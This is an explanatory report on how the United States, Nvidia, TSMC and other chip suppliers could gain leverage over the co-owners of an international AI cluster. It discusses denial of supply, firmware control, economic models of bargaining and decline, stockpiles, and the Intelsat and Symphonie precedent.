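# Chip supply dependence and hardware backdoor risk in a jointly owned AI cluster

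## What is a jointly owned AI cluster, and who supplies its hardware?

A jointly owned AI cluster is a large collection of AI computing hardware that several states own and govern together. Most of the hardware is accelerators, which are chips specialised for training and running AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American firm Nvidia designs for data centres. Leading models require very large numbers of them. For example, Egan reported in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) that the company xAI trained its Grok 4 model on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia GPUs.

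No group of governments owns an AI cluster at the frontier. Private firms hold most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip ownership, put the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Governments could pool their money to build a joint cluster, but a few countries dominate the supply of chips. A supplying member is a co-owner whose firms or laws control something the cluster cannot do without. The two states that matter most are the United States, whose firms design most accelerators, and Taiwan, whose factories make them.

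### A proposal with nine founders

Several writers have proposed that governments build advanced AI together. One unusually concrete plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who now do them. The plan is called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that several countries founded to establish and own a global satellite communications system. Forethought's companion piece, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, argues that Intelsat served both the United States and its allies better than a purely American system would have.

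The plan has nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which Forethought includes because the chip supply chain cannot run without them, which also lets them make threats in a negotiation. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founders to make China more likely to take part, even though the same reasoning would put Taiwan first. Taiwan could join later by buying a stake.

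Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, and companies would get no votes. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries that agree not to train frontier models outside the project, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

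The founders together hold 67%, just over the two-thirds threshold. If companies bought the whole 23% and the threshold applied only to voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could meet the threshold alone. The only remaining check would be the requirement that the other founders consent, which the draft treaty text in the note's appendix omits.

Control over the hardware depends more on which decisions count as major than on the percentages. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes choosing the company that develops the AI, setting constraints on the AI's values, deploying models and admitting members, but not choosing the chips or the firm that maintains them. On a plain reading, those two choices need only a simple majority, so the United States would decide both.

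Half of the project's computing hardware would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Forethought proposes the American share partly because it would make the US government more willing to join, and partly because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States and its supply easier to expand. The plan includes safeguards against an American seizure, such as shared kill switches and splitting the trained model's encrypted files among the founders.

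### Owning, housing and controlling the machines

A party can "have" such a cluster in three senses. Legal ownership is title to the machines, with the votes and profits that go with it. Physical possession lies with the state on whose territory the machines stand, because its police can enter the building and its grid supplies the power. Technical control is the ability to decide what the hardware runs, and whether it runs at all. With modern chips, legal ownership and physical possession bring only part of technical control, although people tend to assume they bring all of it.

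The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is a body through which the European Union and European states buy supercomputers together. Its largest, JUPITER, opened in Jülich, Germany, on 5 September 2025 (EuroHPC JU, *JUPITER*, 2025). It is Europe's first exascale computer, meaning it can perform at least a billion billion calculations a second. Under the hosting agreement, as described by the European Commission, the EU pays half of a budget of up to €500 million, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. EuroHPC and Germany manage access jointly. Access is shared in practice, though the process is clumsy. TechCentral.ie reported that German start-ups struggled with the national procedure, while Tilde, a company from outside Germany, gained access through the EU-wide one.

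JUPITER contains 24,000 of Nvidia's GH200 "superchips", each of which combines a processor and an accelerator, and Nvidia also supplied the network that joins them. According to The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany’s Exascale “Jupiter” Supercomputer*, Europeans had wanted a machine with processors from European companies but got one built almost entirely from Nvidia hardware. Other EuroHPC machines also rely on American companies for their accelerators. LUMI in Finland uses AMD's, and Leonardo in Italy uses Nvidia's.

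The EU and Germany paid for JUPITER, and Germany houses it, but Nvidia, an American company, writes the lowest-level software on its chips. Staff in Jülich decide which scientists get time on the machine and can unplug it, but they cannot write their own replacement for the software that starts the accelerators. Newer data centres are already moving to Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, so owners who want to keep up must buy from Nvidia again.

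The United States does not co-own JUPITER, but under Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan it would be the majority owner as well as the chief supplier. The members would jointly own a project data centre in the Netherlands, and Dutch police could surround it, but its chips would come from an American designer and, most likely, a Taiwanese factory. In the American half of the project, the US government would have majority ownership, physical possession and most of the technical control. Taiwan might own no share and host no data centre, even though its engineers would have made nearly every accelerator in both halves.

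### From design software to a working accelerator

Technical control over an accelerator begins with the software used to design it. A flagship chip has between 50 and 200 billion transistors, far too many for people to arrange by hand. Engineers describe what the chip should do in a specialised programming language, and software turns the description into a circuit, places the parts and routes billions of wires between them. It then checks the result against the factory's rules, which number more than 25,000 for 3-nanometre chips. The process takes one to two years. Three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, hold over 85% of the market, as Kundojjala, Patel and Wong found in *EDA Market Primer* (2026). Their customers mostly rent the software and lose access if they stop paying.

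A firm such as Nvidia uses these tools to design the accelerator. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs.

The foundry needs lithography machines, which use light to print the circuit pattern onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes machines that use it. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, explains in *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) that Canon and Nikon of Japan compete in an older technology with longer wavelengths. The institute counts design, manufacturing equipment and fabrication as the supply chain's critical chokepoints, steps that a handful of firms dominate.

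The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates chip fabrication. It took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share of revenue understates the dependence on it because the figure covers chips of every grade. Clingendael estimates that TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. TSMC's production lines for the 3-nanometre generation and the one before it, which make AI chips, were fully booked.

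An accelerator also needs memory that can supply data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three firms make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of the market and Samsung 33%, both of South Korea, while Micron of the United States had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung led in the third quarter with $8.7 billion in sales to SK hynix's $7.6 billion.

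Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a common base with very fine wiring. TSMC leads in this step too. Zeng (2026) reported for the market research firm IDC that TSMC has raised the monthly capacity target for its packaging process, CoWoS, to 125,000 wafers. According to SemiMedia, two other Taiwanese companies, ASE and SPIL, take orders that exceed TSMC's capacity. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta, many of them Taiwanese, mount the finished packages on server boards with power supplies and network connections. A server board usually also has a small management processor that lets operators restart the machine remotely.

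At this point the accelerator is physically complete, but it can't work without firmware, the low-level software stored in the device that starts it and controls how it runs, including its power use and clock speed. It also needs a driver, a program on the server that passes work to the chip. Nvidia writes both for its own accelerators and issues updates for years to fix bugs and close security holes.

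An owner cannot run different firmware on the chip without the signing key, a secret number that the designer uses to compute a signature for each firmware file. The chip carries a matching public number and uses it to check the signature when it starts. If someone else wrote the file, or even one bit of it has changed, the check fails and the chip does not run it. The public number cannot be used to forge a signature, so taking the chip apart to read it would not help. Signing protects owners against thieves and saboteurs who might plant their own firmware, but it also makes owners depend on whoever holds the key.

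Attestation uses similar mathematics in the other direction. Each chip uses its own secret number to sign a report on its identity and the firmware it is running. The cluster's operator can compare the report with the designer's records of genuine chips and approved firmware. A match shows that the chip is running firmware the supplier issued, but not whether that firmware is harmless.

The table gives the leading firms at each step, with the newest shares.

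| Step | Leading firms and home states | Share or capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German parent) | Over 85% together (May 2026) | Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US); Huawei (China) | Nvidia: about 60% of AI computing power (November 2026), or about 90% of the accelerator market (August 2026) | Hindustan Times; Huxiu (both discussed below) |
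| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands); Canon and Nikon (Japan) in older technology | ASML: all extreme ultraviolet machines (June 2025) | Clingendael |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of foundry revenue (second quarter of 2026) | TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% (second quarter of 2026; rounded) | Counterpoint Research |
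| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE and SPIL (Taiwan) | TSMC's target: 125,000 wafers a month (March 2026) | Zeng |
| Server boards | Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan), among others | – | – |
| Firmware, drivers and updates | The accelerator's designer, most often Nvidia (US) | Follows accelerator design | – |

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI computing power at about three-fifths, while Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts its share of the accelerator market at about 90%. The figures probably differ because Google and Amazon design accelerators largely for their own data centres, and those chips add to the world's computing power but hardly appear in a count of sales. Both companies have begun to sell to outsiders, so the gap may narrow. For now, a group of governments that had to buy its accelerators would face a market in which Nvidia's share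 is closer to 90%. Foundry shares also depend on the definition used. Zeng expects TSMC to reach only 44% in 2026, because IDC's wider definition of the industry includes companies that make chips of their own design.

The table shows that the countries on Forethought's list of founders have uneven roles in the supply chain. The United States leads in accelerator design and the accompanying software, and has two of the three design-software firms. The Netherlands and South Korea each lead one step. Germany has a smaller role through Siemens, as does Japan through older lithography machines. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand lead none. Taiwan, which leads in fabrication and packaging, would not be a founder under the plan.

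## How does supplying the chips become power over the other owners?

Leading a step of the supply chain gives a country power over the cluster's other owners only if they would struggle without that country. Economists, sociologists and political scientists developed this general argument by studying trade, personal relationships, contracts and networks, and it applies to chips with few changes.

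### Theories of dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade becomes a source of power in his book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Every sovereign state can interrupt its own exports. If a customer gains a lot from the trade and would struggle to replace it, the possibility of an interruption gives the exporter influence over the customer's decisions. This can happen even when both sides entered the trade freely and profited from it, because a customer that gains more also has more to lose.

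The economists David Yang and Ernest Liu have since tested Hirschman's predictions against trade data. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Their measure covers all trade, and the American position is far stronger in accelerators, so the measure probably understates what the US government could do to a jointly owned cluster.

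Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, made the idea more exact. Call the supplier A and another member B. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls with how easily B could get it elsewhere, counting the cost of the alternatives. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

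A has this power even if it never makes a demand, and the power extends beyond chips. A chip supplier could ask for a vote on releasing a model, or for a trade concession that has nothing to do with AI.

A country's power also depends on which other country it is dealing with. The United States relies on Dutch lithography machines, so the Netherlands can threaten to withhold them in return, while New Zealand has nothing comparable to withhold.

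Emerson derived four ways for the weaker party to narrow the power gap. It can want less of what the supplier controls, find other sources, make the supplier want more of what it controls itself, or deny the supplier its alternatives, which usually means forming a coalition. A member that gives in to a demand has done none of these and remains exposed to the next one.

Dependence can also grow after the parties sign a contract. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs. Only one other publisher could use the press where it stands, and it would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can extract up to $2,000 a day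 by pushing the price down almost to $3,500, because the owner has no better offer.

The press owner can also demand concessions from the publisher by threatening to remove the press. If the publisher has no other press at hand, the threat is credible even when removal would be illegal, because a newspaper that can't print suffers large losses within days and a court takes much longer to act.

A jointly owned cluster is in the same position as the newspaper. Its owners spend money on buildings, power lines and cooling, and they write software tuned to one designer's chips. These investments are worth much less if the next chips don't arrive. The supplier can hold up a delivery without openly breaking the contract. The press owner in the example can claim breakdowns or high maintenance costs, which are hard to disprove. A chip supplier could similarly blame a late delivery on a shortage, which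 would be plausible while TSMC's lines for AI chips are fully booked.

Klein and colleagues expected firms to solve the problem by bringing both assets under one owner. Joint ownership of a cluster doesn't do that, because the members would own the data centres but not Nvidia or TSMC.

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) moved the argument from pairs of trading partners to whole networks. Global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because large hubs are cheaper to run and newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else.

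The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected competing hubs to appear over time and stressed that interdependence makes both sides vulnerable. Farrell and Newman replied that hubs reinforce themselves in the short to medium term, even if they can change in the long run.

The chip market offers some support to each view. Nvidia faces growing competition from TPUs, the accelerators Google develops with Broadcom. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Google and Broadcom are also American, so a buyer who switches from Nvidia to Google depends less on Nvidia and about as much on the US government.

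### Three levers

Applied to a cluster, these theories yield three levers: denial, embedded control and information.

Denial means withholding chips, spare parts, updates or licences. It works when the owners have few substitutes, when replacing the supplier would take longer than they can wait, and when the supplier loses little by refusing. In an accelerator shortage, Nvidia can sell the chips it withholds from the cluster to other customers and lose almost no revenue.

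Export restrictions can also hurt the supplying state over time. Egan warned that using them heavily could alienate allies and encourage them to build supply chains outside American control. She noted that even close allies were already calling for computing power from elsewhere.

Embedded control means using a function inside hardware that the owners already have. The function might be a declared limit on where a chip can run or a hidden way to switch it off. The supplier can use it at once, without waiting for chips to wear out or become obsolete. This requires that the function works, that the supplier can trigger it, and that the owners can't remove it. Using it openly could also badly damage a chip designer's business, since every other customer would wonder about its own machines.

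The third lever is information gained from the hardware. A supplier may learn how many chips a member has, which firmware the chips run, when they fail and perhaps how heavily the owners use them. Some of this is in orders, repair requests and attestation reports, so the supplier can learn it without a secret function in the chips. A supplier cannot stop a training run with this information, but can use it to judge when a threat would do the most harm. For example, a supplier who knows that a member has few spare chips left can wait until they run out before raising its price.

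Different parties hold different levers, even within one country.

| Party | Denial | Embedded control | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Strong: can refuse export licences, including for a single buyer | Indirect: needs the designer's cooperation, its signing key or secret access | Licence applications, and records it can obtain from firms |
| Chip designer (such as Nvidia) | Strong: can refuse chips, repairs and updates | Strongest: designs the chip and signs its firmware | Sales, support requests and any data the chips report |
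| Taiwan's government | Strong but blunt: could stop exports, which would hit American designers too | Indirect: would need a foundry or packaging firm to alter chips | Export records, and what it can obtain from firms |
| Foundry (such as TSMC) | Strong but blunt: can refuse to make a designer's chips | Possible by altering circuits, but it has no signing key | Chip layouts and production volumes, but little about use |

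Washington and Nvidia can withhold chips from a particular owner, because export licences name the buyer and Nvidia knows who its large customers are. A foundry makes chips for the designer, often without knowing where each one will end up. Taiwan would therefore struggle to withhold Britain's accelerators without also withholding America's, so it could threaten the whole project more easily than a single member.

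### When a state can compel its firms

The table lists a government's powers separately from a firm's because a state cannot always make a company act. Farrell and Newman found that a state needs both legal authority over a hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had both, so they could demand records from the network that banks use to arrange transfers and could exclude countries from it. On the internet, the United States could make its companies hand over information but lacked the institutions to make them cut off other countries. A state that can use one of these powers may therefore be unable to use another.

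The United States has well-developed laws for denying supply. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that Washington required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China in 2025, though it later reversed the decision. American "foreign direct product" rules extend the country's export law to some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. A member buying such equipment from a non-American firm could therefore still need Washington's permission.

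Locating a cluster outside the United States offers little protection from US law. Japan's Noetra initiative, which develops AI models for robotics and industry, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Brookings judges that the cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction, despite Japan's strengths in data and robotics.

The US government has also used export law to cut off a running service. In June 2026, it directed the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

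That order worked quickly because the models ran on computers under Anthropic's control. To disable an accelerator in a Dutch data centre, however, Nvidia would have to do something new, such as sign harmful firmware and get the chip to load it. A law that forbids a company to export does not obviously allow a government to order it to sabotage a customer. The US government might still persuade the company, pressure it through other laws, or obtain the signing key in secret. Its power over embedded control is therefore less certain than its power over denial, and harder for an outside owner to assess.

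Taiwan's government has physical authority over the factories on its territory and could stop shipments at the border. It would find it much harder to make TSMC's engineers secretly alter an American design, because it would need skilled accomplices and the change would have to go undetected in the designer's tests.

### What the supplier could bargain for

A simple model shows how supply can outweigh votes. Suppose one supplier and two funders are considering building a cluster. They can build it only if the supplier and at least one funder take part, and either funder can afford it alone. The completed cluster is worth 1 unit more than it costs, and an incomplete one is worth nothing.

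The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides such a gain according to each party's average contribution. The calculation covers every order in which the parties could join one at a time, and in each order it assigns the whole gain to the party whose arrival makes the cluster possible.

Three parties can join in six orders. In two of them the supplier joins first, and whichever funder joins next completes the project. In the other four, at least one funder has already joined before the supplier, so the supplier completes it. The supplier therefore gets two-thirds, and each funder gets one-sixth. If the cluster were worth $60 billion more than it cost, the supplier's share would be $40 billion and each funder's would be $10 billion.

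Even if the funders held every vote in the project's council, the supplier would still have power over them because they would need it to agree to equip the cluster.

The result depends heavily on the funders being replaceable. If the project needed both of them, all three parties would be equally indispensable and each would get a third. If there were eight funders and any one could pay alone, the supplier would get 8/9, because it would get nothing only when it joined first. In a different model, where two funders bid against each other until neither can do better, the supplier takes everything.

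Funders can improve their position by forming a coalition of the kind Emerson describes. If the two funders agree to join only as a bloc, the supplier faces one partner it cannot do without, and the Shapley value gives each side half. Forethought similarly recommends that a small group of other democracies form a coalition before negotiating with the United States, because they would then have more bargaining power.

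A project that needed both an American designer and a Taiwanese foundry would look different again. With two indispensable suppliers and two interchangeable funders, each supplier gets 5/12 and each funder only 1/12. Taiwan's share would equal America's, even if Taiwan had no equity and no vote. (A competing supplier that could replace the first one would have the opposite effect and help the funders.)

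The model assumes that the parties can divide the gain freely and that the supplier has no other use for its chips. But Nvidia and TSMC have many other customers, so they could hold out for a larger share. Governments also care about things other than their share of the gain, such as their alliances. The fractions are therefore best read as a guide to which parties depend on which others.

They also describe a negotiation that takes place before anything has been built. Once the owners have a working cluster, the supplier can threaten to withhold only future deliveries and support. The strength of that threat depends on how quickly the cluster would decline without them.

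### How fast a cut-off bites

Suppose a cluster loses a fraction *f* of its chips each year and cannot replace them, while its rivals' computing power grows by a factor *g*. After *t* years, its size relative to the rivals, as a share of what it was at the cut-off, is:

((1 − f) / g)^t

If the cluster loses 5% of its chips a year while rival computing power triples each year, its size relative to its rivals falls to about 32% of its starting level after one year and 10% after two. If an agreement holds the rivals at their present size, the cluster's relative size falls only to 95% and then 90%.

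Current growth is close to the threefold assumption. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that total AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown at a similar rate since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

But a project at the frontier would compare itself with the leaders, who are growing faster than the world as a whole. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

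Good data on chip failures are harder to find. SpaceDaily reported that a Meta study of its Llama model found an annual failure rate of 9%. That figure probably comes from faults that interrupted training, many of which do not destroy the chip. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, and faulty high-bandwidth memory was the most common cause. The job still spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training.

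Other evidence suggests that chips can last for years. Sean Goedecke reviewed the available anecdotes and cited a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that the company had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, which went into production in 2020. He also found an online comment about a university cluster with a failure rate below 20% over six years, or under 4% a year.

Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* gives a much shorter, more pessimistic estimate of one to three years of useful life, citing an unnamed Google architect who blamed heat and electrical stress. Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years. Part of the dispute is about when a chip stops being worth the electricity it uses, which matters less to owners who cannot buy a newer one.

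Losing access to repairs may matter more than the chips' natural lifespan. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. After a cut-off, some machines that the vendor would normally repair would stay out of service. If no failed machines returned to service, a cluster would lose about 22% of its hardware in a year at the lower rate and 46% at the higher one. Those are worst cases, since the owners could fix some faults themselves and take working parts from broken servers.

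The table applies the formula to these figures.

| Growth of rival computing power | Hardware lost | Relative size after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year (the illustration) | 5% a year | 32% | 10% |
| 2.6-fold (world capacity) | 9% a year | 35% | 12% |
| 3.3-fold (largest single site) | 9% a year | 28% | 8% |
| Fourfold (Anthropic's spending) | 9% a year | 23% | 5% |
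| 2.6-fold | 2% a month, no repairs | 30% | 9% |
| 2.6-fold | 5% a month, no repairs | 21% | 4% |
| None (rivals capped) | 9% a year | 91% | 83% |
| None | 2% a month, no repairs | 78% | 62% |
| None | 5% a month, no repairs | 54% | 29% |

A cluster cut off from new chips would shrink relative to its rivals mainly because they keep growing. If rivals grew 2.6-fold in a year, the cluster would fall to 38% of its initial relative size even if none of its chips failed. If it also lost 9% of its chips a year, its relative size would halve in about eight months. The dispute over chip lifespans therefore affects the result less than one might expect, unless rivals stop growing.

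Forethought's plan would stop some of that growth, because its members agree to end frontier training outside the project. If this ban held, a member cut off from new chips would decline slowly and have time to negotiate. But the United States would be the country most likely to cut off supply, and it would also gain the most from dropping the ban. If it were willing to break its promise on one, it might break its promise on the other too.

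How much it hurts the owners to be denied chips also depends on what they want the cluster for. If they want to run models they already have, they lose only the hardware that fails, and their service might even improve. Egan reported that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. If the owners kept up with those advances, a cluster that lost 9% of its chips would still do the work of one about 2.6 times its original size after a year. But rivals would have the same algorithms and many more chips, so denial is much more effective against a project that must stay at the frontier.

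Eight months is long enough for diplomacy in an ordinary trade dispute. But Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves very quickly. A supplier might then need to withhold chips for only a short time to gain a lasting lead.

### Stockpiles and lost updates

The owners' obvious defence is to buy spares in advance. If the cluster lost 9% of its chips a year, spares equal to 18% of the cluster would keep it at full size for two years. For a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, those spares would cost about $450 million, using Epoch AI's figure of $25,000 per chip. If hardware failed at 2% a month and nobody could repair it, the owners would need spares equal to 48% of the cluster over the same two years. They would also need spare network equipment, power supplies and management processors,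 since an accelerator is useless if the server around it fails.

Spares do not solve the problem of growth. To match 2.6-fold growth for a year, the owners would need to store chips with 1.6 times the cluster's computing power, plus replacements for failed chips. Few governments would buy that many accelerators and leave them idle. The stored chips would also lose value as designers released better ones. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled. By that estimate, the average chip became about a fifth more powerful.

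If the owners had the electricity and the buildings, they would do better to install the extra chips immediately. Large early purchases might also help them in negotiations by giving them something the United States wanted. Forethought suggests that other democracies could buy as many chips as possible before a project exists and offer to use them only within it. But they would have to buy most of those chips from American companies, under American export rules, and the US government could refuse the licences if it foresaw the plan.

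Brookings recommends that middle powers jointly buy and maintain stocks of accelerators, alongside other measures such as more efficient training. It accepts that none of these measures would close the gap at the frontier. They are meant to stop a single supplier or government from halting the most important uses of AI, which is a more realistic aim for a stockpile. Klein and colleagues had predicted that firms would keep larger inventories because of the risk of hold-up, and they counted this as a real cost, because the money spent on extra stock is wasted unless the threat comes true.

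Losing updates and technical support would hurt more gradually than losing chips. The installed firmware and drivers would keep working unless they needed a licence renewal, but known bugs and newly discovered security holes would remain. The owners could change their training software to avoid some faults, but without the signing key they could not repair the accelerators' firmware.

Skilled staff can make up for part of the lost support. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform that ran large training jobs on roughly 1,700 to 2,100 accelerators. Between March and July 2025, its operators raised the share of hardware failures that software handled automatically from 43% to 98%, and the longest run without a failure grew from 24 hours to 80. But repairs had to wait for the outside company that serviced the accelerators, and automation can keep a job running after a machine fails only if the owners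 have another working machine to move it to.

A stockpile does not protect against control embedded in the chips. The spares would come from the same designer as the chips already running, so they would probably contain the same hidden functions, if there are any.

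## Have supplying states withheld technology from their own partners?

The United States has used its power as a supplier against allies on several occasions. It usually offered them the technology on conditions that limited what they could do with it, and seldom refused outright.

### American rockets for a European satellite

The closest precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought modelled its plan for an AI project. Votes were weighted by investment. At Intelsat's founding in 1964, Comsat, the company that represented the United States, held 61% of the votes and could veto any decision, while all the European members together held 30%. Comsat also managed the system, and American firms supplied nearly all the equipment. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970), other countries' share of satellite contracts was zero for the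 first generation, 3% for the second and 6% for the third.

France and West Germany were charter members of Intelsat, but in June 1967 they agreed to build two communications satellites of their own, called Symphonie. They split the costs and the contracts equally. The CIA thought the two countries wanted to catch up with American aerospace technology, win more of Intelsat's contracts and gain political influence over satellite communications. But they had no rocket that could put Symphonie into its orbit. Europa, a rocket several European countries were developing together, had not yet put anything into orbit.

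The United States was willing to launch satellites for its allies, within limits. A month after the Symphonie agreement, the White House issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967), in which the US government reserved the right to refuse technology critical to a communications satellite if the buyer would use it in a way that conflicted with a single global system. The same limits applied to launches, even of experimental satellites. Officials did not have to accept a buyer's account of its plans. They would enforce the policy through export licences, some from the Commerce Department, which now licenses AI chips.

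In 1968, Symphonie's directors asked the American space agency, NASA, to launch both satellites. NASA said it would, for a fee, if the two sides could agree that Symphonie was experimental. The directors took this as a refusal to launch any European satellite that went into regular service.

The Europeans gained from Intelsat's permanent charter, agreed in 1971, which took away Comsat's veto and allowed regional satellite systems that were technically compatible with Intelsat and did it no significant economic harm. But a regional system still needed a rocket to launch its satellites. In October 1970, Alexis Johnson of the US State Department had offered to launch a European satellite unless Intelsat found against it, regardless of how the United States itself voted. The Europeans understood this to mean that two-thirds of the members would have to oppose the satellite to stop it. Four months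 later, after pressure from Comsat and the American aerospace industry, Johnson told them that two-thirds would have to support it. Intelsat had 77 members, so if all of them voted, Europe would need 52 supporters instead of 26.

Some American officials thought this went too far. In August 1971, Johnson proposed to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the United States guarantee a launch if two-thirds of Intelsat approved it or if the United States had no objection. *Items of Interest* (1971), a memorandum by NASA's deputy head, George Low, records the meeting. Nixon's science adviser and his head of telecommunications policy called the terms a "blatant U.S. veto" and wanted to sell the Europeans rockets they could launch themselves for any peaceful purpose.

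The final offer, which Johnson sent in September, was close to his proposal. The United States would launch satellites that Intelsat recommended, and expected to launch any others it had supported. In all other cases, it would decide after considering whether the Europeans had changed the design to meet the objections. The United States had thus given up its veto in Intelsat's votes but recovered much of it by controlling the rockets. If a European satellite fell short of a two-thirds vote, the United States would decide whether it flew. The same could happen in a jointly owned AI cluster if the members negotiated hard over voting shares but left the supply of chips to the supplier's export law.

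Johnson also said that the United States would expect to support an example European system it had already examined. The Europeans then asked for a firmer commitment to a specific system. In June 1972, Johnson objected to that system's cost to Intelsat's users, its orbital position and the area it would serve, which included North Africa and parts of the Middle East.

### Europe builds its own rocket

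The Europeans had disagreed for years about whether to depend on American rockets. Britain argued in 1966 that the Europa rocket would be outdated and uncompetitive by the end of the decade, while France wanted independence. In 1971, the European space research organisation, ESRO, adopted a compromise under which it would prefer a European rocket if it cost no more than 125% of a comparable foreign one. If the United States refused a launch, that ceiling would no longer apply, and ESRO would accept the full cost of producing the rocket and even of developing it. A group of chip buyers could adopt a similar rule, paying a limited premium for a second supplier in ordinary times and whatever it cost after a refusal.

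Meanwhile, NASA invited the Europeans to help develop the Space Shuttle and other future spacecraft, and its head hoped they would abandon their own rocket. They would have to pay at least 10% of the Shuttle's projected $10 billion cost, and $1 billion was roughly what they expected to spend on developing a rocket. At first, the United States offered launches only if Europe contributed substantially to the American programme, but Johnson dropped that condition in 1971.

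American officials feared dependence too. In March 1972, Low noted that some in the White House opposed giving the Europeans an active part in the programme, partly because they might later "hold us up" over their piece of it. The strongest member of a joint project may therefore refuse to depend on its partners, even when that dependence would reassure them.

Europa failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973, which left Symphonie without a rocket. The Soviet Union could not launch it before 1976. The United States could launch it in 1975, and in June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American terms. They confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if it entered regular service. American Delta rockets launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Both worked for more than eight years, but they carried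 experiments and demonstrations, not the commercial traffic France had hoped for.

By then, Europe had decided to build another rocket, Ariane. Ministers approved it in July 1973, and it first flew in 1979. Hubert Curien, then president of the French space agency, called Symphonie the father of Ariane. Intelsat itself launched a satellite on an Ariane in October 1983, and the rocket later won most of the world's commercial launches.

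American conditions strengthened the argument for independence and weakened the British case against it, but they probably would not have produced Ariane on their own. France also had other reasons to want its own rocket, including its quarrel with the United States over nuclear weapons and NATO, and Europeans had begun work on Europa before Symphonie existed.

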